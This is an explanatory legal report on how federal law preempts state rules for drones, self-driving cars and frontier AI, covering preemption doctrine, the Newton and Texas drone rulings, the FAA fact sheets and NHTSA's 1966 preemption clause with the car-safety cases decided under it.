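# State Rules for Drones, Self-Driving Cars and Frontier AI, and Their Preemption by Federal Law

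## How federal law displaces state rules

In the United States, Congress and the fifty state legislatures can both regulate a new technology, and the states acted first on several recent ones. Nevada authorized self-driving cars on its public roads in 2011, when no federal rule addressed them. States began passing laws on drones, which federal law calls unmanned aircraft systems (UAS), in 2013, and the first general federal rule for flying small civil drones followed in June 2016. In September 2025, California enacted a safety law for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. As of December 2026, Congress had passed no statute regulating such models.

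A first-mover state is one that legislates before Congress and most other states. Whether its rule survives federal action depends mostly on preemption, the displacement of state or local law by federal law. Courts have struck down some state rules as preempted, and Congress has overridden others. Many have survived, either because the federal law left room for them or because a proposed federal law never passed.

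Companies that sell nationally tend to favor preemption because without it they may face a patchwork of differing state rules that they must meet at the same time. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer from the research service that advises Congress, lists the usual arguments. Supporters point to uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment, that state officials are closer to voters, and that state courts compensate injured people whom federal regulators overlooked.

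### Express, field and conflict preemption

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" regardless of state law. Courts ask whether Congress intended to displace state law, and they distinguish several types of preemption based on how it showed that intent.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly bars state rules. The federal meat inspection law, for instance, bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court relied on those words to strike down California's extra rules for slaughterhouses, even though a slaughterhouse could have obeyed both sets of rules.

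Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. It occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state law. For example, Arizona made it a state crime to break a federal rule requiring noncitizens to carry registration papers. The Arizona law added no new duties, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2012 because Congress had occupied the whole field of alien registration.

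Conflict preemption covers state rules that clash with federal law. The clearest conflict is impossibility, where nobody can comply with both laws. In the Court's example, if federal law forbade selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbade selling any with less than 8%, nobody could lawfully sell an avocado there. Under a looser test, a state rule is also preempted if it is an obstacle to what Congress or an agency was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a plaintiff argued under state injury law that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems so that costs would fall and drivers would gradually accept airbags. The Court held that the lawsuit would defeat that plan. Eleven years later, it let a similar suit over rear seatbelts proceed because giving carmakers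 a choice there served no significant federal objective.

As those two car cases show, the outcome can depend heavily on how a judge reads federal purposes, and some justices dislike this. Justice Thomas rejects obstacle preemption altogether, and Justice Gorsuch has joined a call to abandon it, though Adkins and colleagues describe this as a minority view on the Court. The Court has also warned against inferring field preemption merely because federal rules are long and detailed. But it has applied its own presumption against preemption inconsistently. Under that presumption, federal law leaves the states' traditional powers over health and safety alone unless Congress clearly meant otherwise. The primer lists seven decisions between 2000 and 2013 in which the Court ruled for preemption without applying the presumption. The text of the federal statute, where there is one, is therefore the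 safest basis for predicting how a dispute will be decided.

Congress can also protect some state laws from preemption by writing a savings clause. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, lets states regulate nuclear plants for purposes other than protection against radiation. California used this power to block new plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because the state's concern was economic. If California had given radiation safety as its reason, federal law would have preempted the same restriction. In 2019 the Court limited this inquiry into motive to state laws that touch core federal powers. State drone laws raise a similar problem of purpose.

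### Presidents, agencies and the Commerce Clause

A president cannot void a state statute by executive order. An order instructs the executive branch, while the Supremacy Clause gives precedence over state law to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, makes this point about Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025 to push back against state AI laws. Bullock also notes that the order does not claim to preempt those laws. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that an order gives the Justice Department no new grounds for suing a state.

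A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law when Congress has given the agency authority over the subject, so Steptoe's law firm commentary, *Executive Order on AI*, slightly overstates the point when it says only Congress can preempt. An executive order can tell agencies to use such authority, sue on existing grounds, or withhold grants. For AI, the difficulty is finding a statute that gives an agency this authority.

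The Constitution also limits state laws where Congress has not acted. The dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce, bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses in favor of their own. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court may also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. Bullock argues, however, that a 2023 ruling on California's pork rules leaves little room for such claims against state AI safety laws.

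### Floors, ceilings and moratoria

Preemption also varies in how much it leaves to the states. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The federal hazardous waste statute, for example, expressly lets states impose more stringent requirements than its own. A federal ceiling bars states from imposing stricter rules than the federal one. A moratorium bans state rules for a set time and need not replace them with a federal rule.

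The best-known permission for stricter state rules began as an exception to a ban. Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) traces it to the Air Quality Act of 1967, which barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but allowed an exemption for any state that had adopted such standards before March 30, 1966. Only California had, so Congress in effect rewarded it for acting first. California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver each time, and the agency must grant it unless certain disqualifying conditions apply. By 2025 the state had received more than 100 waivers. Congress later let other states adopt California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have adopted some of California's standards.

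This arrangement had lasted almost six decades when Congress voted in May 2025 to cancel three waivers. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a recent federal regulation by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, and 11 states sued the same day, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). One canceled waiver had allowed California to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied against the state's rules. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

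California objected that the fast procedure does not apply because a waiver is not a regulation. Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*, reported that a federal judge sided with the state on September 2 and blocked the later submission by preliminary injunction. The suit over the 2025 cancellations was still pending on that date. The text of the Clean Air Act's exemption did not change during these disputes, so a state's permission to go further can depend on the agency and Congress at the time as well as on the statute.

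The federal spam law of 2003 set a ceiling that displaced a stricter state rule. In September of that year, California banned unsolicited commercial email to or from the state unless the recipient had agreed beforehand, starting January 1, 2004. In December, less than three months after the governor signed that law, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which let companies send commercial email until the recipient asked them to stop. The act also preempted state statutes that expressly regulate commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibit falsity or deception. California's consent requirement therefore never took effect, but its ban on deceptive messages survived.

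In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz sought a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The ban would have gone further than the spam law in one respect, because companies would have had no federal duty to meet in exchange. According to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), the Senate voted it down almost unanimously in July, and Congress later kept similar language out of the annual defense bill.

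### The traditional division of authority

For cars, the federal government regulates the vehicles themselves and leaves their use to the states. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets and enforces safety standards for new vehicles and manages recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic laws, inspect cars if they choose to, and regulate insurance and liability. NHTSA described this division in *AV Policy Section II*, a 2016 fact sheet on a model policy for states, and repeated it in nearly the same words a year later, under a new president, in *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*.

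Self-driving vehicles, in which an automated system does all the driving at least on some roads or in some conditions, complicate this division of authority because their software is both vehicle equipment, which the federal government regulates, and the driver, which states regulate. In 2017 NHTSA "strongly" encouraged states to leave the safety design and performance of automated driving to the federal government. The federal vehicle safety statute helps explain why this was only a request. Its preemption clause bars a state standard only where a federal standard already covers the same aspect of performance and the state's standard is not identical, so it preempts little where no federal standard for automated driving exists. The statute also preserves lawsuits under state common law, subject to conflicts like the one in the airbag case.

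Federal law leaves states less room to regulate aircraft than cars. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has exclusive authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace, and its *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023) applies all three types of preemption to drones. A state may not set flight altitudes, license drone pilots or require safety equipment. It also may not enforce its own copy of an FAA safety rule, although it may adopt a car safety standard identical to the federal one. States may still regulate land use and zoning, privacy, trespass, harassment, police surveillance and where drones take off and land.

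According to the FAA, federal and state authority over drones is divided by subject, regardless of altitude. A state or local law with a permissible aim can still be preempted if it keeps drones out of too much airspace. A city that banned all drone flights to protect privacy would very likely lose in court, as Newton, Massachusetts, did over a similar ordinance in *Singer v. Newton* (2017). A privacy rule limited to low flights over schools or parks would be more likely to survive. Commercial operators may have a further defense, because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 expressly preempts state laws related to the prices, routes or services of licensed air carriers. The FAA is asserting its own authority, and its fact sheet does not bind courts, but its claim to exclusive control of air safety rests on decades of rulings about ordinary aircraft.

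For frontier AI, Congress has not assigned model design to a federal agency and model use to the states, and no federal statute requires a license to train or release a model. A company challenging a state AI safety law therefore has no preemption clause to cite and no obvious argument that federal law occupies the field. In 2025, Bullock doubted that many of the state laws targeted by the executive order were vulnerable to preemption without significant new federal regulation. The Brennan Center counted at least 40 states that had enacted laws regulating AI or addressing its risks since 2019, though most of those laws cover narrower matters such as hiring or health care.

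### Enabling and restrictive laws

First-mover laws can be mainly enabling or mainly restrictive. Enabling laws permit a technology or confirm that it is legal, while restrictive laws add duties, conditions or bans. MultiState's *Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview by a government-relations firm, places Florida and Arizona near the enabling end. Florida allowed testing of self-driving cars by statute in 2012 and later opened its roads to cars with no human driver, while Arizona's governor invited testing by executive order in 2015. California required companies to obtain a permit, carry insurance and file reports, but its rules also gave them a lawful way onto the road, so a law can be partly enabling and partly restrictive.

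The distinction between enabling and restrictive laws matters for preemption because a company has little reason to ask Congress to remove a law that permits its business. An enabling law can also block other rules. For example, by MultiState's count, 14 states had barred their own cities from regulating self-driving cars. States had less opportunity to pass enabling laws for drones and frontier AI. Only the federal government can license a drone flight, so state drone laws mostly restrict particular uses or express support for the industry. Frontier AI developers needed no state's permission to begin, so a state safety law almost inevitably restricts them, even if its duties are light.

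The dates below show how the state and federal actions interleaved.

| Technology | Early state laws | Main federal responses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 2011: Nevada authorizes operation on public roads. 2012: Florida allows testing. | 2016: NHTSA issues a national policy with a model for states. 2017: NHTSA issues revised guidance; the House passes the SELF DRIVE Act, but the Senate does not. |
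| Drones | 2013: state laws begin; at least 44 states have them by July 2023. | 2012: Congress orders a plan to integrate drones into the airspace. 2016: FAA issues its Part 107 rule for small drones. 2025: FAA proposes its Part 108 rule for flights beyond the operator's sight. |
| Frontier AI | September 2025: California enacts SB 53. December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act. | July 2025: the Senate rejects a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. December 2025: the president signs Executive Order 14365. |

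Mobility Engineering Technology's *Automated Driving* is the source for Nevada being first, and the 2016 car policy is NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016). The states did not always act before Congress. Congress had told the FAA to make room for drones before the state drone laws began, and the states filled the gap while the agency wrote its rules. National Academies' *Evolving Law on Airport Implications by Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017) reports that at least 38 states considered drone bills in the 2016 legislative session alone, and 18 passed 32 measures. The federal work is still unfinished. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 3, 2026, four days before the statutory deadline, that the final rule remained under review. With frontier AI, the Senate rejected a ban on state rules two months before California passed its law.

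### Evidence on what became of the state rules

Court rulings and agency legal opinions are the strongest evidence that federal law displaced a particular rule. They cover only the rules that someone thought worth challenging, and a ruling on one city's drone ordinance may settle little about another city's. Federal bills and policy documents show what Congress and the agencies attempted. A failed bill did not change any state law, though state legislators may have written laws with it in mind.

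Drafting records, such as lobbying disclosures, testimony and company language that reappears in a statute, can establish that a rule was industry-shaped, meaning that a regulated company demonstrably influenced its text or scope. They cannot establish lock-in, which occurs when an early rule persists because changing it has become costly, even where people would now prefer another. Comparing state statutes over time helps, since amendments and repeals count against lock-in. The comparison can also reveal diffusion, the spread of a policy from state to state by learning, competition or copying, although similar wording alone does not show which of these caused the spread.

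Deployment and crash figures come closest to measuring consequences, but they are also the easiest to misread because companies choose where to operate. A state with few rules may have many self-driving cars because of its laws, or because it has dry weather and wide, straight roads.

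## Court rulings and federal legal opinions on state drone laws

In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress ordered the FAA to plan how to safely integrate civil drones into the national airspace. The act contained no clause preempting state drone laws, and the agency took four more years to finish its general rule for small drones. State legislatures first addressed surveillance. In 2013 Virginia suspended most police use of drones for two years, and Florida required police to get a warrant before using a drone to collect evidence, except in emergencies. Texas made it a crime that year to photograph people or private property from a drone with intent to conduct surveillance. From 2015 it also banned low flights over refineries, power plants and other sensitive sites. By July 2023 at least 44 states had drone laws, including laws on prison contraband, firefighting and registration.

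A law that binds only a state's own police raises little difficulty over preemption, because a state may decide how its officers work. Rules for private pilots are harder to defend. In 2016 the Senate passed a bill that would have expressly barred states from regulating the design, registration or operation of drones, but Congress left that clause out of the act it adopted that July. The FAA also declined to put a preemption clause in its 2016 rule, because it thought such disputes needed "a case-specific analysis". Courts have therefore had to decide most drone cases by implied preemption, inferring what Congress and the FAA intended.

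### Singer v. City of Newton

Newton, a suburb of Boston, adopted a drone ordinance in December 2016, mainly to protect residents' privacy. It covered drones weighing less than 55 pounds and set a fine of $50 after one warning. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone pilot's certificate, sued over four of its provisions. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), Judge William Young struck them down and left the rest of the ordinance in force.

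| Newton's rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Owners must register every drone with the city clerk. | Struck down |
| No flight below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission. | Struck down |
| No flight over city property, at any height, without the city's permission. | Struck down |
| No flight beyond the operator's line of sight. | Struck down |
| No flight that interferes with manned aircraft. | In force, unchallenged |
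| No surveillance or invasion of places where people reasonably expect privacy. | In force, unchallenged |

Singer first argued field preemption, and Judge Young disagreed. When it published its 2016 rule, the FAA wrote that privacy and some other aspects of drone use "may be best addressed at the State or local level", and Young reasoned that an agency expecting local rules could not have occupied the whole field. Newton read the same passage as permission to regulate drones alongside the FAA. Young rejected that reading too, and examined whether each of the four provisions conflicted with federal law.

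On registration, Young relied on a 2015 fact sheet in which the FAA declared that federal registration was the only registration for drones in navigable airspace. No state or city could add its own without the agency's approval, the FAA said, and Newton had not asked for it. The city argued that federal law left a gap, because an appeals court had recently held that the FAA could not make hobbyists register their model aircraft. Young did not decide whether a town could fill that gap, since Newton's rule applied to all drones.

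Newton required private landowners' consent for drone flights below 400 feet over their land, and the city's consent for flights at any height over its own land. Because the FAA generally requires small drones to stay below 400 feet, the two rules together meant that nobody could fly one anywhere in Newton without permission from whoever owned the ground below. Young concluded that this amounted to a ban on drones and thwarted Congress's order to integrate them into the airspace. The reasoning is the same as in the airbag case, where a state rule failed because it obstructed a federal plan.

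Newton's line-of-sight rule resembled the FAA's but lacked two of its options. The FAA lets a designated observer help keep the drone in view, and it can waive the requirement. Young also cited appeals court decisions that treat aviation safety as an exclusively federal field, including one that struck down a Rhode Island law requiring drug tests for airline pilots.

As a result, lawyers have described the ruling differently. Dorsey's *Local Drone Regulation and Federal Preemption* (2017), a law firm commentary, stresses that the court treated aviation safety as exclusively federal. Daily Journal's *Local drone law preempted in first of its kind ruling* emphasizes that Young declined to find field preemption and did not decide whether federal airspace reaches down to the ground. Both accounts are accurate, because the field Young refused to recognize was drones as a whole, and aviation safety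 is a smaller field within it.

Young noted that Newton was free to redraft the rules he had struck down, but the law firm Locke Lord (2017) doubted that the city could achieve much that way. Newton appealed, but the First Circuit dismissed the appeal in December 2017 without ruling on the merits. As a district court ruling, Young's decision does not bind other judges, though they may follow it.

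### The Fifth Circuit on Texas's law

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld a narrower set of restrictions. Two press associations and the freelance journalist Joseph Pappalardo had sued Texas officials over the surveillance and no-fly provisions of the state's drone law. The surveillance provisions had at least 21 exemptions, including ones for police, for academic work by professors and students, and for images of public property, but none for the press. The no-fly provisions banned flights below 400 feet over prisons, large sports venues and critical infrastructure such as refineries. They exempted commercial operators who complied with FAA rules, although Texas no longer appears to offer that exemption for prisons.

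In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*, the trial judge dismissed the preemption claim in 2020, then struck down both parts of the law in 2022 as vague and in violation of the First Amendment. The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in October 2023 and issued a revised opinion in January 2024. In the revised opinion, Judge Don Willett held that journalists have no constitutional right to conduct aerial surveillance of private people without their consent. The court also affirmed the dismissal of the preemption claim, which concerned only the no-fly provisions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2024.

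Willett started from the presumption against preemption. Like Young, he took the FAA's 2016 statement about state and local rules as proof that the agency had not occupied the field. He also relied on a fact sheet that the FAA had issued in July 2023, shortly before the court heard the case. It gave examples of local rules that would probably survive preemption, including low-altitude security restrictions over certain critical infrastructure. Willett concluded that the FAA had expressly permitted Texas's rule. The journalists argued that the no-fly provisions were also an obstacle to a uniform national airspace, but he answered that the FAA "has never pursued such goals" for drones.

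That answer is the weakest part of the opinion. In the same fact sheet, the FAA claims exclusive authority over aviation safety and airspace efficiency, which is a claim to uniformity on those subjects. *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments Against Texas Drone Laws*, a commentary from the law firm Wiley, accuses the court of misreading the fact sheet and warns that other judges may do the same.

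The example that Willett relied on also assumed that drones could still cross the site at higher altitudes. FAA rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, except close to tall structures, so a ban up to 400 feet leaves most of them no lawful way to cross the site. Texas's exemption for commercial operators answers much of this objection and would have been a firmer basis for the result than the claim that the FAA never sought uniformity, but Willett did not mention it in his preemption analysis.

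The two decisions are easier to reconcile than their language suggests, because Newton restricted flight across a whole city, while Texas restricted it over particular sites and allowed many commercial pilots to fly there. Neither judge had to rule on the many possible restrictions between these two, such as a county ban on drones over every park and school.

### The FAA's fact sheets of 2015 and 2023

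The 2015 fact sheet recommended that states consult the FAA before restricting altitudes or flight paths, banning drone operations or otherwise regulating navigable airspace. Some readers took this to mean that such rules were allowed. Lawyers at the FAA and the US Department of Transportation rejected that interpretation in a footnote to the replacement, *Updated Fact Sheet (2023) on State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. They wrote that consultation would not change the scope of preemption and that the FAA did not envision regulating drone safety jointly with the states.

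Under the FAA's 2023 test, a state or local drone rule is preempted if its purpose is aviation safety or airspace efficiency. A rule with another purpose, such as privacy, generally survives unless it impairs drones' reasonable use of the airspace or conflicts with an FAA regulation.

According to the FAA, a state may not, for example, designate drone "highways", lease air rights above its roads for drones, or dictate how operators mark their aircraft. A state may forbid people to photograph prisons or oil refineries from a drone, restrict hunting with drones, require police to get a warrant for drone surveillance, and decide where an operator may stand. The FAA prefers that states regulate what people do with drones rather than where drones fly, and it notes that many existing laws on harassment or voyeurism already cover misuse.

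The FAA has changed its position on local drone registration. In 2015 it barred states and cities from adding their own registration requirements without its approval, and Newton lost its case partly for that reason. In 2023 it listed registration among the subjects that states and cities may regulate, provided that the requirement is ministerial, meaning routine paperwork, and does not regulate safety or airspace use, even indirectly. A town that wants only a list of drone owners now has a better case than Newton had.

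The Airline Deregulation Act protects only drone companies that hold economic authority from the Department of Transportation to provide interstate transport. It preempts any state law that directly refers to or significantly affects these companies' prices, routes or services, whatever the law's purpose. An ordinance that the Act preempts for a delivery company can therefore still apply to a hobbyist.

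The fact sheets do not bind courts, because the FAA issued them without the public comment that a regulation requires. Young gave weight to the 2015 version under the doctrine of deferring to an agency's reading of its own rules. *Local Drone Law Struck Down by Federal Preemption*, a commentary from the law firm Holland & Knight, called his reliance on the fact sheet unusual. The Supreme Court later limited this deference, in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), to an agency's considered, official readings of genuinely ambiguous rules.

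Courts give even less deference to an agency's opinion that federal law preempts a state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a case about drug labels, the Supreme Court said that the weight of such an opinion depends on its thoroughness, consistency and persuasiveness. The FAA has been inconsistent on registration, which weakens its position there. Its position on aviation safety is much stronger because earlier rulings on ordinary aircraft support it.

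### The case for state authority at low altitude

The main argument for giving states more control comes from property law. *United States v. Causby* (1946) concerned military planes that flew 83 feet above a North Carolina chicken farm and ruined the business. The Supreme Court held that the government had in effect taken some of the farmer's property. It said landowners own as much of the space above the ground as they can use in connection with the land, but no longer all the air up to the heavens. The Court did not specify in feet how high that ownership extends.

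Federal law defines navigable airspace as the air above the minimum flight altitudes in FAA regulations. For airplanes, these are generally 500 feet over open country and 1,000 feet over towns. Supporters of state authority infer that the air below those altitudes, where almost all drone flight takes place, is subject to trespass, nuisance and zoning law, which states have always governed.

Several legislators tried to write this idea into law as a fixed altitude. In 2015 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made it trespass to fly a drone less than 350 feet above someone's land without permission, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it. In 2017 Senators Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, were among the sponsors of the Drone Federalism Act, which would have preserved state and local power to impose reasonable restrictions on the time, manner and place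 of drone flights below 200 feet. A House bill of the same year, the Drone Innovation Act, also used a 200-foot line. Congress enacted neither bill, nor a later one by Senator Lee on drone zoning. Jason Snead and others at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also argued for leaving more of the low-altitude airspace to states.

The FAA replies that regulatory authority is divided by subject rather than altitude. It notes that it sets no minimum altitude for drones and requires them to fly low, and it maintains that navigable airspace extends to the ground. A practical argument also supports the FAA, since a state-controlled layer of 200 feet would take up half of the 400 feet normally available to small drones, and every flight would have to pass through it.

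The FAA does accept that states may punish drone flights in the "immediate reaches" of someone's property when they substantially interfere with the owner's use and enjoyment of it. The sponsors of the 2017 bills would have let states act below 200 feet without proof of interference. The FAA's rule fits *Causby* better, because the Court in that case considered damage to the farmer's use of his land, but it requires homeowners to prove harm each time. A fixed altitude limit would be simpler to enforce, but it would stop many flights that bother nobody.

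Courts have had few chances to settle the point. In 2015 William Merideth of Kentucky shot down a drone flying over his property. The drone's owner, David Boggs, asked a federal court to declare that it had been in navigable airspace and was not trespassing. The court dismissed the suit in 2017 because it belonged, if anywhere, in state court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed these questions in 2020 and found the law still unsettled.

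### Federal rules still in progress

While this argument continued, Congress chose a federal procedure for one of the matters that Texas had regulated itself. Section 2209 of a 2016 aviation act gave the FAA 180 days to set up a process for operators of certain fixed sites to request restrictions on nearby drone flights. The agency published a proposal almost ten years later, on May 6, 2026, as *Designation—Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026). The FAA (2026) later extended the comment period, which had been due to close on July 6, so section 2209 still had no working process in the summer of 2026.

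Eligible sites would include energy facilities, refineries, chemical plants, amusement parks, railroad facilities and state prisons. Congress added railroads in 2018 and prisons in 2024. Each applicant would have to show that a restriction is needed for aviation safety, the protection of people and property on the ground, or national or homeland security. The FAA estimates that more than 9,000 facilities could obtain restrictions and that each application would cost $5,000 to $10,000.

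Under an ordinary restriction, many pilots operating under the FAA's commercial rules, including its small-drone rule, could still cross the site if they broadcast their identity, notified the site and crossed as quickly as practicable. Recreational flyers would mostly have to stay out. The FAA reserves near-total restrictions for especially sensitive sites, such as those of the military and intelligence agencies.

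The agency repeats the division of state laws in its 2023 fact sheet and adds that the rule should reduce confusion about who controls access to the airspace. A final rule along these lines would probably leave Texas's infrastructure ban in a reasonable position, since Texas also exempts commercial pilots who follow FAA rules. A state ban over prisons with no such exemption would be more vulnerable to challenge, because it would ground pilots whom the FAA had decided to admit. Its defenders could still point out that the FAA lists laws against delivering contraband to prisons among those likely to survive.

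The other unfinished rule, Part 108, concerns routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which delivery companies need to expand. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025, almost a year late, and in January reopened part of it for comment on how drones and crewed aircraft should avoid each other. Ryan reports that the White House's regulatory review office has had the final version since July 10, 2026. The rule could displace some local laws even without a preemption clause. Once the FAA authorizes these flights on stated conditions, a local ban on them, like Newton's, will directly contradict federal permission.

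Some states have challenged the federal rule instead of writing their own. In September 2026, Harris County, Texas, and 15 states, including New York, California and Massachusetts, sued in the Second Circuit, arguing that the FAA did not adequately study the effects of more drone deliveries, including the safety risks (Shepardson, 2026, *US states challenge FAA environmental review of commercial drone package rules*). Their claim rests on the agency's duty to review environmental effects, so winning would force it to do more analysis but would not give the states any new power over drones.

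### A town with three drone rules

Suppose a town, citing privacy and quiet, requires every drone owner to register and bans both take-off from its parks and flight below 300 feet.

The registration rule is the hardest to decide. Under the 2015 fact sheet and Young's ruling, it would fail, as Newton's did, unless the FAA had approved it. Under the 2023 fact sheet, it would probably survive if the clerk merely recorded a name, an address and a description of the drone, because an owner can comply with both federal and town registration, and a list of owners doesn't obstruct the FAA's goals. It would probably fail if the clerk could refuse people who had not passed a safety course, or if owners had to paint a town number on their drones, because training and markings are federal subjects. A steep fee on every drone in a delivery fleet might also fail under the Airline Deregulation Act if it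 significantly affected the company's prices or services.

The park rule should survive a preemption challenge. A town can decide what people may do on its own land, and the FAA accepts that states and cities may choose where drones take off and land, since this has no direct effect on where they fly. A pilot can still launch from the sidewalk and fly over the park. A town-wide ban on take-off would be a harder case. FAA rules normally require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, so few people could launch from outside the town and still fly over most of it, and the ban would work much like Newton's.

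Some towns have begun to use this power against delivery companies. *For Drone Deliveries in Flight, Local Policy in the US Lives on the Ground* (Kaye, 2026) reports that Westborough, Massachusetts, and North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, have moved to restrict or prohibit launch sites for delivery drones. Portland, Oregon, was preparing to vote on an emergency moratorium on them. Land-use law favors the towns, but a company could argue that banning its launch sites from an entire city significantly affects its routes and services. It is uncertain how a court would weigh these two principles.

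The ban on flight below 300 feet would almost certainly be preempted. If the council's records showed that it was worried about drones falling on people, the ban would be a safety rule and would be preempted for that reason alone. A privacy purpose would avoid that problem, but the ban would still restrict flight too much. Small drones would have only the band between 300 and 400 feet, and they could not lawfully reach it because they would have to climb through the banned airspace. Near some airports the FAA's own ceiling is below 300 feet, so drones would have no airspace left. An exception for take-off and landing would help, but the town would still be closing most of its usable airspace. If the town limited the ban to its schools and a water treatment plant, and let drones cross above, the ban would be close to the examples that the FAA approves.

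### Laws that nobody has challenged

Rulings such as these make the legal limit fairly clear in extreme cases, such as a rule that closes a whole city to drones or one that protects only a refinery. They are a poor guide to how many state and local laws exceed that limit. Locke Lord observed in 2017 that many drone rules around the country contained provisions similar to those Young had struck down, and the judgment against Newton did not repeal any of them. Newton kept its ban on interfering with manned aircraft, which is more plainly a safety rule than several of the provisions it lost, because Singer did not challenge it.

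People have little reason to sue over a $50 fine, and those who want to may not be able to. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury. In the Texas case, Willett held that the journalists could not bring their vagueness claim because there was no credible threat of prosecution. State police had issued a few warnings and citations but had never arrested anyone under the law, and the one known prosecution was a county's case against a man who had secretly photographed his neighbor. The preemption claim went ahead only because a photographer, Brandon Wade, testified that the law had cost him thousands of dollars in lost work. A hobbyist who stopped flying would have had no lost income to show.

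A law can also change behavior without being enforced. *The Dallas Morning News* barred its photographers from using drones because of the Texas statute and dropped the policy after the trial judge blocked enforcement. Haynes Boone's *Fifth Circuit Reverses Ruling on Texas Drone Law*, a law firm commentary, notes that journalists had to comply again once the appeals court reversed the ruling.

Towns are still proposing rules like the ones Newton lost in court. TechSpot's *Drones could be banned over most public spaces in this Colorado city* (2026) reports that the council of Wheat Ridge, Colorado, discussed an ordinance in August 2026 that could ban drones over most public spaces. Until then, the city had relied on the FAA's rules.

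## Federal bills and agency policy on self-driving cars

Congress never enacted a general preemption clause for drones, but it enacted one for cars in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Under the act, carmakers certify that their own models meet NHTSA's safety standards. In 2017 and 2026, members of Congress tried to add a broader clause for self-driving vehicles. None of their bills had become law by early December 2026, so the 1966 clause remains the main federal limit on what states may require of these vehicles.

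### The 1966 preemption clause

The clause bars a state standard that differs from a federal standard on the same aspect of performance, but only if the federal standard is "in effect", according to the official text on GovInfo. A company challenging a state rule under this clause must therefore show that a federal standard in effect covers the same aspect of the car's performance.

The Supreme Court took the first of those requirements literally in *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995). Crash victims in Georgia had sued truck makers for selling trucks without antilock brakes. NHTSA had issued a standard on truck brakes, but an appeals court suspended it in 1978, and the agency had not replaced it when the crashes happened. The manufacturers argued that the lack of a standard was a federal decision to leave truck brakes unregulated. All nine justices rejected the argument, and the lawsuits went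 ahead.

Self-driving cars are mostly in the same position as those trucks. NHTSA's standards cover the parts that a human driver uses, such as brakes, mirrors and lamps, and the protection of people inside the car. No standard yet measures how well software drives. The clause would therefore preempt a state rule requiring robotaxis to carry brighter headlamps than other cars, but it would not apply to a rule requiring their software to pass a road test. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said in July 2026 that federal standards do not require a steering wheel, although some refer to one indirectly, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A state could therefore probably require one under present law.

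States and cities may also set higher standards for vehicles they buy for their own use. A city could require better brakes than federal law does on its own driverless shuttles, but not on a company's robotaxis.

### Lawsuits after *Geier* and *Williamson*

A second clause preserves suits under common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue. Carmakers argued that a jury verdict could still amount to a state standard, because finding a car defective for lacking an airbag would in practice require the company to install airbags. In a brief in *Geier*, TLPJ, a public-interest law firm founded by trial lawyers, replied that the preemption clause does not mention common-law claims, even though Congress knew about lawsuits over car design when it wrote the act.

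Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for a five-justice majority, accepted part of that reply. He reasoned that if the preemption clause covered lawsuits, the other clause would have almost nothing left to protect. But he held that the other clause does not protect a lawsuit that conflicts with a federal standard under ordinary preemption principles. For 1987 models, the standard required airbags or other automatic restraints in only a tenth of each company's cars, with the share to rise each year. A verdict requiring an airbag in every 1987 Honda Accord would have undone that schedule. The four dissenters objected to preempting state law based on purposes that the regulation did not state.

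*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned a passenger who died in the rear seat of a 1993 minivan while wearing a lap belt with no shoulder strap. The Court allowed the suit without dissent. NHTSA had let carmakers choose the type of belt mainly because it thought shoulder belts in such seats would cost too much for the benefit. Breyer wrote that if a judgment about cost were enough for preemption, nearly every federal standard would set a maximum as well as a minimum.

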